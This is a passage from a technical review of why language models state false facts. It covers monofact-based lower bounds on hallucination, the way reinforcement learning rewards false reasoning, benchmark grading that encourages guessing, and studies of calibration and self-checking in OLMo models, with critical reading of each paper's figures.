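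They then tested the models on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. The best a model can do with a stranger is to reproduce the overall frequencies, and its average loss is then the entropy of the birthplaces:

$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c).$$

With 100 equally common birthplaces, the entropy is $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. A model that instead puts half of its probability on one arbitrary city and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of 5.24, because the guess is nearly always wrong. A loss above the entropy therefore indicates overconfidence. The models' loss on people outside the training data rose above the entropy soon after the stall ended, just as they started to answer correctly about people in the training data.

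The models were less confident about people they had not read about than about people they had, and a detector could use that difference. The biographies contained no examples of declining to answer, but post-training could teach a model to use the difference when deciding whether to answer.

The experiments also separate the effect of the data's order from that of its content. When a few people appear much more often than the rest, the stall is shorter, but the model then learns the rare people more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this tradeoff by training on a subset of people first and on everyone afterwards. This schedule reached 94.9% accuracy with 128,000 people. Having fewer people to learn does not alone explain the gain, because a model trained on only 83,000 of them scored 97.7% on those, equivalent to 63.3% of all 128,000.

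### Web pages, science or a mixture

Real corpora also differ in where the text comes from. In an early comparison, *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three models from the first years of large open releases. Falcon was trained mostly on web pages, Galactica mostly on scientific writing, and GPT-NeoX on the Pile, which is more varied. GPT-4 split each answer into statements and judged whether each was true. Its judgments matched those of human annotators 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the subject. The table shows the share of answers with at least one false statement.

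| Subject | Falcon, 40 billion parameters | Galactica, 30 billion | GPT-NeoX, 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 53.3% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Finance | 39.6% | 58.9% | 60.6% |
| Science | 36.8% | 41.7% | 47.0% |
| Education | 47.8% | 51.8% | 61.2% |
| Open domain | 62.0% | 52.2% | 61.6% |

Li and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that specialised text greatly reduces hallucination in its own field. Galactica did worse than Falcon on science and barely better on biomedicine, the two subjects where scientific text should have helped most. Galactica looks better against GPT-NeoX, but GPT-NeoX is the smallest of the three models. The models also differ in how much training text they used and how it was cleaned. A fair test would train one architecture on the same number of tokens from each mixture, which is feasible at the size of the smallest Olmicro.

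Comparing checkpoints of a single model holds its size constant. Li and colleagues tested 11 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan 2, trained on about 0.2 to 2.4 trillion tokens. Its scores on general benchmarks improved with more training, but its hallucination rate fluctuated. Overall, the rate fell in biomedicine, science and the open domain and rose in finance and education. With a public training corpus, a researcher could check whether the finance text had become rarer or more contradictory between two checkpoints.

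### An attempt to correct imbalance

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attributes factual hallucination mainly to unequal frequencies within a corpus. Suppose a corpus contains "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times and "Brand B shoes are blue" once. A model that ignores the brand and nearly always predicts red has an average loss of only about 0.008 on the last word, so learning the exception would reduce the average loss very little. But the loss is still lowest for a model that learns both facts, so the imbalance alone doesn't make a model ignore the brand. Limited capacity or forgetting between rare exposures must also contribute.

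Their remedy lowers the probability of the popular wrong answer while raising that of the right one. They ask a base model to complete a fact, collect its most probable wrong answers, and apply direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that normally belongs to post-training. For a true answer $y_T$ and a false one $y_F$ to the prompt $x$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_T \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_T \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_F \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_F \mid x)}\right).$$

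Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DPO can reduce this loss by making the false answer less likely without making the true one more likely. Liu and colleagues therefore add the ordinary next-token loss on the true statement.

The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions in which many of the facts are obscure.

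| Model | Before | DPO alone | Next-token training alone | Both (PretrainRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

The combination did better than either part alone in all three models. The size of the advantage is less certain for Llama because next-token training on true statements cut its accuracy almost in half, and that baseline run may have gone wrong.

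The results also provide little evidence about whether imbalance caused the errors. The training corpora of Qwen3 and Llama 3 are undisclosed, and Liu and colleagues took the wrong answers from the models themselves, so the method would target a confident error whatever caused it. It also corrects base models after pretraining is finished. Running it on Olmo 3 and counting how often the rejected answers appear in Dolma 3 would test both whether imbalance causes the errors and whether the method reduces them.

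### What fine-tuning changes

Post-training alone can shift the rate of false statements by several percentage points. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, the 7-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA, on different sets of 40,000 examples. On average, 25% of the statements in its biomedical answers were false after training on everyday chats, compared with 32% after training on task-specific exercises.

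Some apparent improvements may only reflect shorter answers. After the easiest and hardest examples were removed from an enlarged set, 65.9% of finance answers contained a false statement, compared with 69.7% for the original set. But the average share of false statements in an answer stayed at 31%, as would be expected if the model made fewer claims and got the same proportion wrong.

Training a model on facts that are new to it is a particular risk. Later work cites *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) as evidence that this can increase hallucination. A common explanation is that such training rewards the model for asserting things it has no basis for.

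The biography experiments suggest a second mechanism, in which learning new facts damages old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss of performance but not the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the layers that store associations between names and attributes.

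Fine-tuning on people who appeared in the pretraining data, but only rarely, caused no such collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to almost 70%. The harm from a fine-tuning example may therefore depend on whether the pretraining corpus contained the fact, which researchers can check only if the corpus is public.

### Learning from its own mistakes

Reinforcement learning can teach a model falsehoods that no dataset contains. The model writes several attempts at each question, usually with reasoning before the final answer. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, but the update makes the whole text of a successful attempt more probable. An attempt that correctly answers "Mount Everest" earns the reward even if its reasoning placed the mountain in Arizona.

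Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain such statements. They trained six models, including Ai2's Olmo 3 7B Think and the older OLMoE, on 3,609 questions from each of two sources. The first source was questions about stories and articles, and for these they started from base models that they had further pretrained on those texts. The second was TriviaQA, for which they started from the finished assistants. GPT-4.1-mini extracted false statements from successful attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as an option.

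Their score for a false statement $h$ is

$$m(h) = (\text{average recall of } h \text{ after the update}) - (\text{recall of } h \text{ just before it}),$$

where recall means that the model picks the false statement. For comparison, they computed the same score for false statements from questions that the model did not train on. Over all models and both sources, the scores averaged 4.83 percentage points for rewarded statements and 0.17 for the others. The results for Ai2's models were:

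| | Olmo 3, stories | Olmo 3, trivia | OLMoE, stories | OLMoE, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded false statements | +5.11 | +4.24 | +6.88 | +5.58 |
| False statements from other questions | −0.02 | +0.66 | +0.55 | +0.14 |
| Chose "none of the above" before the update | 20.7% | 26.7% | 15.5% | 29.8% |
| Chose "none of the above" after the update | 15.4% | 18.5% | 10.3% | 24.6% |

The last two rows come from a version of the test in which "none of the above" was the correct choice. Olmo 3 became less likely to reject its own false statement after training had rewarded it.

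Retracting a statement did not help. On TriviaQA, Olmo 3's score was 4.01 for statements that were later retracted in its reasoning and 4.15 for those that were not. False claims were common in this reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini judged that 39% of the sentences about trivia and 54% of those about the stories contained one.

The effect was strongest for the hardest questions, probably because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, weighs attempts. It compares each reward with those of the other attempts at the same question:

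$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards}}.$$

If a model makes eight attempts at a question, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a single correct attempt gets a weight of 2.65, while seven correct attempts get 0.38 each. Training therefore reinforces a false statement in the single correct attempt about seven times as strongly as it would in one of the seven. This weighting is useful for a hard mathematics problem, because the rare success may contain a method worth learning, but a rare success at recalling a name contains no such method.

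A second pass through the questions did not generally erase the false statements, and a penalty for drifting from the original model lowered Olmo 3's score on the stories only from 5.11 to 4.61. Picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, however, and Atmakuru and Goyal do not treat their scores as rates of hallucination in ordinary use. The log-probability of the statements given the original question, which they also tracked, rose sharply after the update and stayed up. The comparison with other questions doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of practice on a topic. False statements from unsuccessful attempts at the same questions would be a closer match.

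### Assigning an error to a stage

Neither the pretraining corpus nor the post-training datasets need contain a false statement of this kind, so a search for its source may find nothing. HALoGEN's scheme would then label the error Type A if the corpus contained the correct fact and Type C if it did not, but neither label shows at which stage the model went wrong. Comparing checkpoints can. Ai2 released checkpoints and data for every stage of Olmo 3, so a researcher can have each checkpoint complete the same sentence, "Dorothy Hodgkin was born in", and compute how far Oxford is ahead:

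$$M = \log p(\text{Oxford}) - \log p(\text{Cairo}).$$

The change in $M$ over a stage is that stage's contribution. The values here are invented:

| Checkpoint at the end of | $M$ | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | −0.9 | |
| Mid-training | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Imitation of example answers | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Learning from preferences | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | +0.5 | +0.8 |

The answer changes from Cairo to Oxford during reinforcement learning, but imitation had already removed more than half of Cairo's lead, which the final answers alone would not show. The researcher would next search both stages' data for Hodgkin. If the imitation examples include a page that gives Oxford, that page is a likely cause. For reinforcement learning, the published data may hold only the question and the correct answer, and the false sentence would be in the model's own attempts during training.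 Unless the developer saved those attempts, the researcher has to generate new ones from a checkpoint within that stage.

The search may also find nothing about Hodgkin, even in the right stage. In the biography experiments, training on facts about new people was enough to damage what the model had learned about others. To test for this, the researcher can rerun the stage without the unfamiliar facts and check whether the model still ranks Cairo first, which takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

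## Must a calibrated model make up facts it saw only once?

A calibrated base model that writes freely must make up some statements, though it need not be wrong about the particular facts it saw only once. The share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text gives a minimum rate at which it makes things up. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for an idealised corpus without errors. The result does not apply to an assistant that can decline to answer, and it is unclear how close real base models come to the kind of calibration the proof requires.

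### How facts seen once predict facts never seen

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody could work that out from other sentences. The fact that 17 is less than 252,395 is systematic, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having read it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get systematic facts wrong.

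A model can only guess at an arbitrary fact that is missing from its corpus, so the argument starts with how common such facts are. Suppose each of a million documents states one fact, and 200,000 of these facts are monofacts, meaning they occur exactly once. The monofact rate is then 20%. If someone removes a document at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining documents lack its fact. A new document from the same source is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it states a fact the corpus lacks.

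This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing. The algebra behind it is short. If a document states a given fact with probability $q$, all $N$ documents miss that fact with probability $(1-q)^N$. Summed over all facts, the expected chance that the next document states an unseen one is

$$\sum q\,(1-q)^N,$$

while the expected monofact rate is

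$$\frac{1}{N}\sum N q\,(1-q)^{N-1} = \sum q\,(1-q)^{N-1}.$$

The terms differ only by a factor of $1-q$, which is almost exactly 1 for a rare fact.

More text may not lower the rate much. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are very common and most are rare, as with words, a constant share of the items often appears exactly once, however large the sample.

### From calibration to a minimum rate

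Calibration usually compares a model's confidence with how often its claims are true. Kalai and Vempala instead compare how often the model generates a statement with how often that statement appears in documents. Suppose a model generates each of 1,000 statements with probability 0.0001, so that together they make up 10% of its output. The model is calibrated on this group if they also make up 10% of the statements in new documents, even if some are common and others never appear.

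Let $g(y)$ be the probability that the model generates statement $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that a new document states it. After sorting the statements into groups $B$ with similar values of $g$, the calibration error is

$$\text{CE} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{B}\sum_{y \in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|} - g(y)\right|,$$

where $p(B)$ is the total probability of the group in new documents and $|B|$ is the number of statements in it.

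In the example, new documents contain unseen facts 20% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated model must also generate unseen statements about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these statements will be false, because the model cannot distinguish true ones from false ones and the false ones far outnumber the true. For every lunch that Wilkins ate, there are countless others that she did not. A model that only repeated statements from its corpus would never generate a false one, but its calibration error would be at least 0.20 because it would assign zero probability to the unseen facts.

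The theorem turns this into a lower bound on the hallucination rate $h$, the share of generated statements that are false:

$$h \;\geq\; \hat{\mu} - \text{CE} - \frac{3e^{-m}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{N}}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat{\mu}$ | Monofact rate | 0.20 |
| CE | Calibration error | 0.05 |
| $m$ | Sparsity: there are at least $e^m$ false statements for each true one | 20 |
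| $\delta$ | Largest chance that the bound fails for a given set of facts and documents | 0.05 |
| $N$ | Number of training documents | 1,000,000 |

The third term allows for unseen statements that happen to be true, and with $m = 20$ it is about a ten-millionth. The last term, 0.0054, allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate. The minimum is therefore $0.20 - 0.05 - 0.0054$, or about 14.5%.

The proof assumes that documents are independent draws from a source that does not change, that each document states at most one fact, and that all these facts are true. The most restrictive assumption is that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model could learn the habit and guess tomorrow's lunch. Versions of the theorem that allow some unseen statements to be more likely than others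 give a weaker bound.

False statements must also vastly outnumber true ones. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the third term is $3/(0.05 \times 364) \approx 0.16$. This is more than the 14.5%, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

No general argument could prove a minimum hallucination rate much above the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that picks a random unseen statement with probability $\hat{\mu}$ and a random seen one otherwise. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most $\hat{\mu}$, though it would be useless as a language model. A calibrated model can also hallucinate far more than the minimum. A model that generated every possible statement equally often would be perfectly calibrated, but nearly everything it wrote would be false.

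The theorem does not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, the invented book or article. Publishers, libraries and writers list most publications in several places, so few references should be monofacts. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited model capacity is the cause instead. That fits Hron and colleagues' finding that even their best models got some facts in their training data wrong.

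### Why an assistant can escape the bound

The 2024 theorem has no prompts, and it has no place for "I don't know", which is in any case an unlikely continuation of most web text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both. They treat the model as a classifier that calls a response valid if its probability exceeds a threshold, and they test it on an even mix of valid responses and random errors. If $V$ is the set of valid responses and $E$ the set of errors, then

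$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \text{calibration gap}.$$

The calibration gap is the difference between the share of training responses above the threshold and the share of the model's own responses above it. A model that cannot tell correct responses from errors will misclassify close to half of the mix, so nearly all of its own responses will be errors.

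The inequality also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He". It therefore cannot match "her mind" or "his mind" to the subject, and errs at least half the time.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the monofact rate with the singleton rate, the number of prompts that receive an actual answer exactly once in training, divided by the number of training examples. With probability 99%, the error rate is at least

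$$\text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{\text{wrong answers per prompt}} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \text{calibration gap}.$$

This version works for birthdays, since $2/364$ is only 0.005, but it needs more data. With a singleton rate of 20% and a gap of 0.05, the minimum is under 3% for a million examples and 14% for a billion.

Neither version makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but its outputs would look nothing like ordinary text, so it would have a large calibration gap. Post-training can make a language model behave more like this program.

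Post-trained models still guess, however. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time. They blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

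They propose that each question state a confidence target $t$ and that graders deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $c$ then expects

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $c > t$. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. The incentive to guess under the usual grading is beyond dispute. But Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both kinds of grading, so they have not shown how much of today's hallucination it accounts for.

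### Changing the monofact rate

The bound's terms are hard to measure in real text, so researchers have tested it mainly on artificial data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on film facts that each list an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As they raised the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts were repeated, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

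The rise fits the theorem. It stops at 50% rather than 100%, which the bound allows because calibration error grew along with the monofact rate. But part of the rise may have another cause. If two films share a director, a bigram model can start describing one and finish with the other. Samples with more monofacts also contain more different films, which creates more chances for this error.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small language models from Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2 families on invented biographies. Again, data with fewer monofacts led to fewer hallucinations. They also tried to reduce hallucination by making calibration worse. For T5-Small, with a monofact rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same.

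Repetition probably works by making the model return to a few facts it knows well. It teaches the model nothing about the other facts, and Miao and Kearns warn that the model may bring up the repeated ones too often. The result also depends on the type of model. In GPT-2, which has the same general design as Pythia and OLMo, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. These findings only weakly support keeping duplicates in a pretraining corpus.

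### Calibration error can also raise hallucination

A model can lose calibration without hallucinating less, even though calibration error enters the bound with a minus sign. Differentially private training is an example. It limits how much a single training example can influence the model by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise. A parameter $\varepsilon$ measures how much influence remains, so smaller values mean stricter privacy.

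Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They chose GPT-J because it was pretrained on the Pile, which let them pick articles it could not have been trained on. They then had it write articles on AI topics from the new data and checked the claims against the originals. When the model was fine-tuned without differential privacy, the originals supported 37.7% of its claims on average, compared with 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. GPT-J before fine-tuning scored 32.9%. The difference at $\varepsilon = 16$ was not statistically significant for these topics.

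To look for a mechanism, they repeated the bigram experiment with facts about people, foods and places. Hallucination rose steadily as they added more privacy noise to the model's counts, which moves probability towards combinations that never occurred in the training data. Repeating some training facts, as Miao and Kearns had done, moves probability towards facts in the data, and it lowered hallucination modestly. Both changes can increase calibration error. Both results are compatible with the theorem, because calibration error lowers only the guaranteed minimum rate of hallucination, so the actual rate can still rise.

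Noise can also stop a model from learning a fact that appears often in its training data. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. It is therefore hard to tell what a model has learned from how often facts appeared in training, unless the training method is also known.

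### The same unseen statements include discoveries

If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and very few are, a model has almost no chance of stating a new truth. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a study led from Johns Hopkins University, drops this assumption for science, where existing knowledge makes some untested ideas plausible. If each plausible candidate has a one in five chance of being true, a model that proposes such candidates will produce, on average, four falsehoods for every discovery. More generally, if the chance lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among the candidates lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$.

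The researchers trained two models with downloadable weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on materials recorded in a public database by November 2024. The models then had to name materials added to the database between then and September 2025, given their chemical elements and properties. A "monofact" here was a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurred in only one training example. Within 16 attempts, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new materials when no training example was a monofact and 27.8% when all of them were. A second task, in which models proposed changes to DNA sequences, showed the same trend.

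Hallucinations and discoveries rose together on other materials from the November 2024 database that were held back from training. This supports the idea that both come from the probability a model gives to unseen statements. Some of the supposed hallucinations may be valid materials, since the test accepted only the one on record.

More monofacts could also help by making the training data more varied. To rule this out, the researchers kept the number of different element sets at 5,000 and the number of examples at 10,000, and discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. But raising the rate also gave some sets more examples. Each set had two examples when there were no monofacts, while at the highest rate 4,000 sets had one example and the other 1,000 had six each. The gain may come partly from the sets with six examples, which show a model how materials made of the same elements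 differ.

### Are base models calibrated in this sense?

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should make the calibration gap small. They consider multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a number $s$ and rescaling the whole distribution to add up to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the training loss with respect to $s$ equals the gap in magnitude. If the gap isn't zero, a slight change to $s$ would reduce the loss, and training should already have made that change.

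The argument covers only one threshold, while the 2024 theorem needs calibration across all the groups. It also concerns the average loss over the source of the text, not one sample from it. The loss during a single pass through a large corpus comes close to that average because each batch is new to the model, but the loss over many passes through the same text does not. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, calibration error stayed roughly flat across monofact rates after one pass. After three or five passes, it rose with the monofact rate, and extra monofacts no longer brought more discoveries. However, the study defined calibration as how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, which differs from the theorem's definition.

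Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This finding also concerns the model's confidence in its answers, here among four options, rather than how often it makes a statement without being asked about it.

Izzo checked this more closely by comparing Pythia's next-token probabilities after a phrase with how often each token follows that phrase in the Pile. The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the 20% of phrases with near-perfect agreement, the distance was at most 0.0056, so Pythia's probability for any set of next tokens was within 0.56 percentage points of the set's share in the Pile. Izzo sampled equally from bands of phrase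 length and frequency, so the 20% figure does not apply to ordinary text.

At the other extreme, many of the largest distances come from phrases that occur only once or twice. The Pile contains "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" once, so the token that follows it has a probability of 1 in the corpus. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia spreads its probability over many continuations, so the distance is close to 1. This isn't evidence of poor calibration, because the theorem compares a model with the source of the documents, which would surely continue the phrase differently at other times. A model that reproduced the Pile exactly would have a distance of zero from it but would still fail the theorem's test of calibration.

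The poor match for common phrases with many continuations is more informative, since chance has little effect on their counts. Among phrases with at least 10,000 occurrences, the rank correlation between distance and variety of continuations was 0.81 for the largest model. One such phrase, a fragment of Java code that comes just before a variable's name, occurs 14,151 times. The token after it is about as uncertain as a choice among 310 equally likely tokens in the Pile, but among about 1,000 for the model. If models also spread their probability too widely over names and dates, they would probably hallucinate more than the minimum, as the models with privacy noise did.

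Izzo's results concern single tokens, so they cannot supply a value for the calibration error in the bound. The theorem is about whole statements, each of which may be worded in many ways. Kalai and Vempala point out that models based on three-word sequences are naturally calibrated token by token but write mostly gibberish.

A model that matched its source perfectly would still repeat the errors in what people write. The theorem assumes that the corpus contains no errors, so real text should lead to more hallucination than the bound requires.

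### Counting monofacts in a real corpus

A researcher would need Dolma's monofact rate to calculate the theorem's bound for OLMo. Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of all posts about everyday events such as lunches might state a fact that occurs only once, but this is an illustration, not a measurement. Miao and Kearns and the Johns Hopkins team both set the rate themselves when they built their training data. Izzo counted phrases rather than facts.

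The answer depends heavily on what counts as one fact. "Hodgkin was born in Cairo" may occur in hundreds of documents, while a sentence that adds the hospital and the hour may occur in only one. The more detail each fact includes, the higher the monofact rate. Facts also overlap, since anyone who had lunch at a restaurant on Tuesday has also been to that restaurant.

Web pages usually state many facts, so dividing the number of monofacts by the number of documents can give a rate above 100%. If a million documents contained three million monofacts, for example, the rate would be 300%. Dividing by the number of statements instead keeps the rate from exceeding 100%, but the theorem requires independent draws, and statements on the same page are not independent. Copied pages aren't either, and a single copy is enough to stop a fact from being a monofact. Removing the Pile's many duplicates could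 therefore raise its monofact rate considerably.

The number of monofacts found also depends on the search method. An exact phrase search would overcount them, and counting documents that mention both the person and the place would undercount them.

A monofact rate for one kind of fact, such as birthplaces, would be easier to measure than one for all facts, and more useful, because Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a separate minimum hallucination rate for each kind. A random sample would be enough to estimate it, since the monofact rate is the chance that a randomly chosen statement appears nowhere else in the corpus. A researcher could draw 1,000 birthplace statements from Dolma at random, search for each one elsewhere in the corpus, and have a second language model or a person check the matches. If the true rate were 20%, the sampling error would be about 2.5 percentage points either way.

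## Where does a model's stated confidence come from?

When a model states that it is 95% sure, that figure is generated text like the rest of its answer. It may depend as much on how people write about certainty as on what the model's training data contains about the subject. Most of the evidence comes from OLMo 2, and some of it is weaker than the published headlines suggest.

### Three measures of one answer

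Suppose again that a model gives Oxford as Dorothy Hodgkin's birthplace. A researcher can measure its confidence in three ways, which may disagree, as in this invented case:

| Measure | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads off the probability that the model gave to "Oxford" | 0.55 |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for the probability that its answer is correct | 0.95 |
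| Self-checking | Shows the model the question and the answer and asks for a verdict | "Incorrect" |

Token probability concerns words, not claims. Part of the remaining 0.45 may belong to "She was born in Oxford", which makes the same claim. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, so researchers often take the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities:

$$P_{\text{norm}} = \sqrt[n]{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n},$$

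where $p_i$ is the probability of the answer's $i$-th token, given the question and the earlier tokens.

The model states 0.95 because those tokens were likely to follow a request for a probability. Next-token training doesn't force that figure to match the 0.55. In self-checking, the model judges a finished answer, so the check tests recognition instead of recall, and the result can also reflect a tendency to favor one verdict. None of the three measures the kind of calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which concerns how often a model makes a statement unprompted.

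### Questions from the corpus and about later events

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several such measures in the OLMo 2 assistants with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, using facts that the models had read and facts that they could not have read. To test facts the models had read, they sampled web pages, Wikipedia articles and academic papers from the pretraining corpus and had a Qwen model write four-option questions about them. To test facts the models could not have read, they used questions about events after 25 March 2025, some from RealTime QA, a collection of news questions, and others based on Wikipedia articles about current events. Each model answered every question 11 times, and accuracy is the average share of correct answers, so guessing scores 25%.

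The models did much better on the corpus questions. The largest got 80% to 83% of those right, but only 42% of the RealTime QA questions and 61% of those on current events. Whether the material was in the training data mattered much less in mathematics. The same model solved 90.1% of a set of school word problems from its training data at the first attempt, and 87.6% of similar problems that were not in it. A model can apply a method of calculation to new problems, but it can't work out a recent election result without a source.

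### Do models know rare facts that they fail to give?

Ye and colleagues also compared entities from the top third by frequency with entities whose names occur exactly once in the corpus. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 86.5% of questions about the frequent entities and 53.6% of those about the rare ones. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is correct. The probe scored 84.3% on the rare entities. Comparing this score with the model's 53.6% accuracy, they conclude that models encode rare facts internally but often fail to express them.

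The two percentages measure different things. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The probe estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and its score is the average of those estimates over the correct answers only. A probe that rated every answer as certainly correct would therefore score 100% without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

The same tables include a fairer comparison. A second classifier, also trained on internal activity, rates all four options and is scored on how often it rates the correct one highest. Guessing would again give 25%. The table compares this score with the accuracy of the models' own answers, for rare entities and for the full set of current-events questions.

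| Model | Rare entities: model's answers | Rare entities: classifier | Current events: model's answers | Current events: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.6% | 75.7% | 47.5% | 67.1% |
| 13B | 60.9% | 77.5% | 52.6% | 74.8% |
| 32B | 68.2% | 79.4% | 60.5% | 75.0% |

On rare entities, the gap is 22 points for the smallest model, 17 for the middle one and 11 for the largest. It is smaller than the headline figure and, as Ye and colleagues found, narrows with model size.

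But the gap on current events is about as wide, at 20, 22 and 14 points, and the models can't have stored facts about events that had not happened yet. Some of those questions may be answerable from older knowledge, but I think it's more likely that the classifier has also learned what a correct option tends to look like. (On RealTime QA the gap is narrower, between 4 and 13 points.) The answer format may also be part of the problem, since the models had to reply with a single letter. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy on rare entities from 53.6% to 63.3% but didn't help the largest, which presumably had no trouble answering with a letter. Models may well hold rare facts that they fail to give, but these results don't show how many.

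### Self-checking by model size

The paper's other main finding is that models judge their own answers reliably on content they trained on (83%) but no better than chance on later events (49%). Those figures apply to the 32-billion-parameter model when it reasons in writing before answering, not to the smaller models. The table gives the shares of correct answers and correct self-checks, in that order, both without written reasoning.

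| Questions | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers in the corpus | 75.5% / 28.0% | 79.8% / 62.5% | 83.0% / 83.8% |
| Web text in the corpus | 70.1% / 34.3% | 74.3% / 55.7% | 80.2% / 79.7% |
| RealTime QA, filtered | 33.9% / 61.3% | 38.2% / 49.5% | 43.6% / 54.8% |
| Current events, filtered | 32.9% / 66.3% | 36.4% / 48.4% | 43.8% / 53.5% |
| RealTime QA, unfiltered | 24.6% / 70.8% | 32.0% / 57.2% | 41.8% / 66.9% |
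| Current events, unfiltered | 47.5% / 58.9% | 52.6% / 55.1% | 60.5% / 64.3% |

(For the 7B model on unfiltered RealTime QA, another table in the paper has 61.3%, which may be the filtered figure copied by mistake.)

The smallest model's self-checks were right about twice as often on later events as on the corpus. It had not become wiser about unfamiliar subjects. If a model gets a share $a$ of its answers right, approves a share $r$ of the right ones and rejects a share $s$ of the wrong ones, its self-checking score is

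$$a\,r + (1-a)\,s.$$

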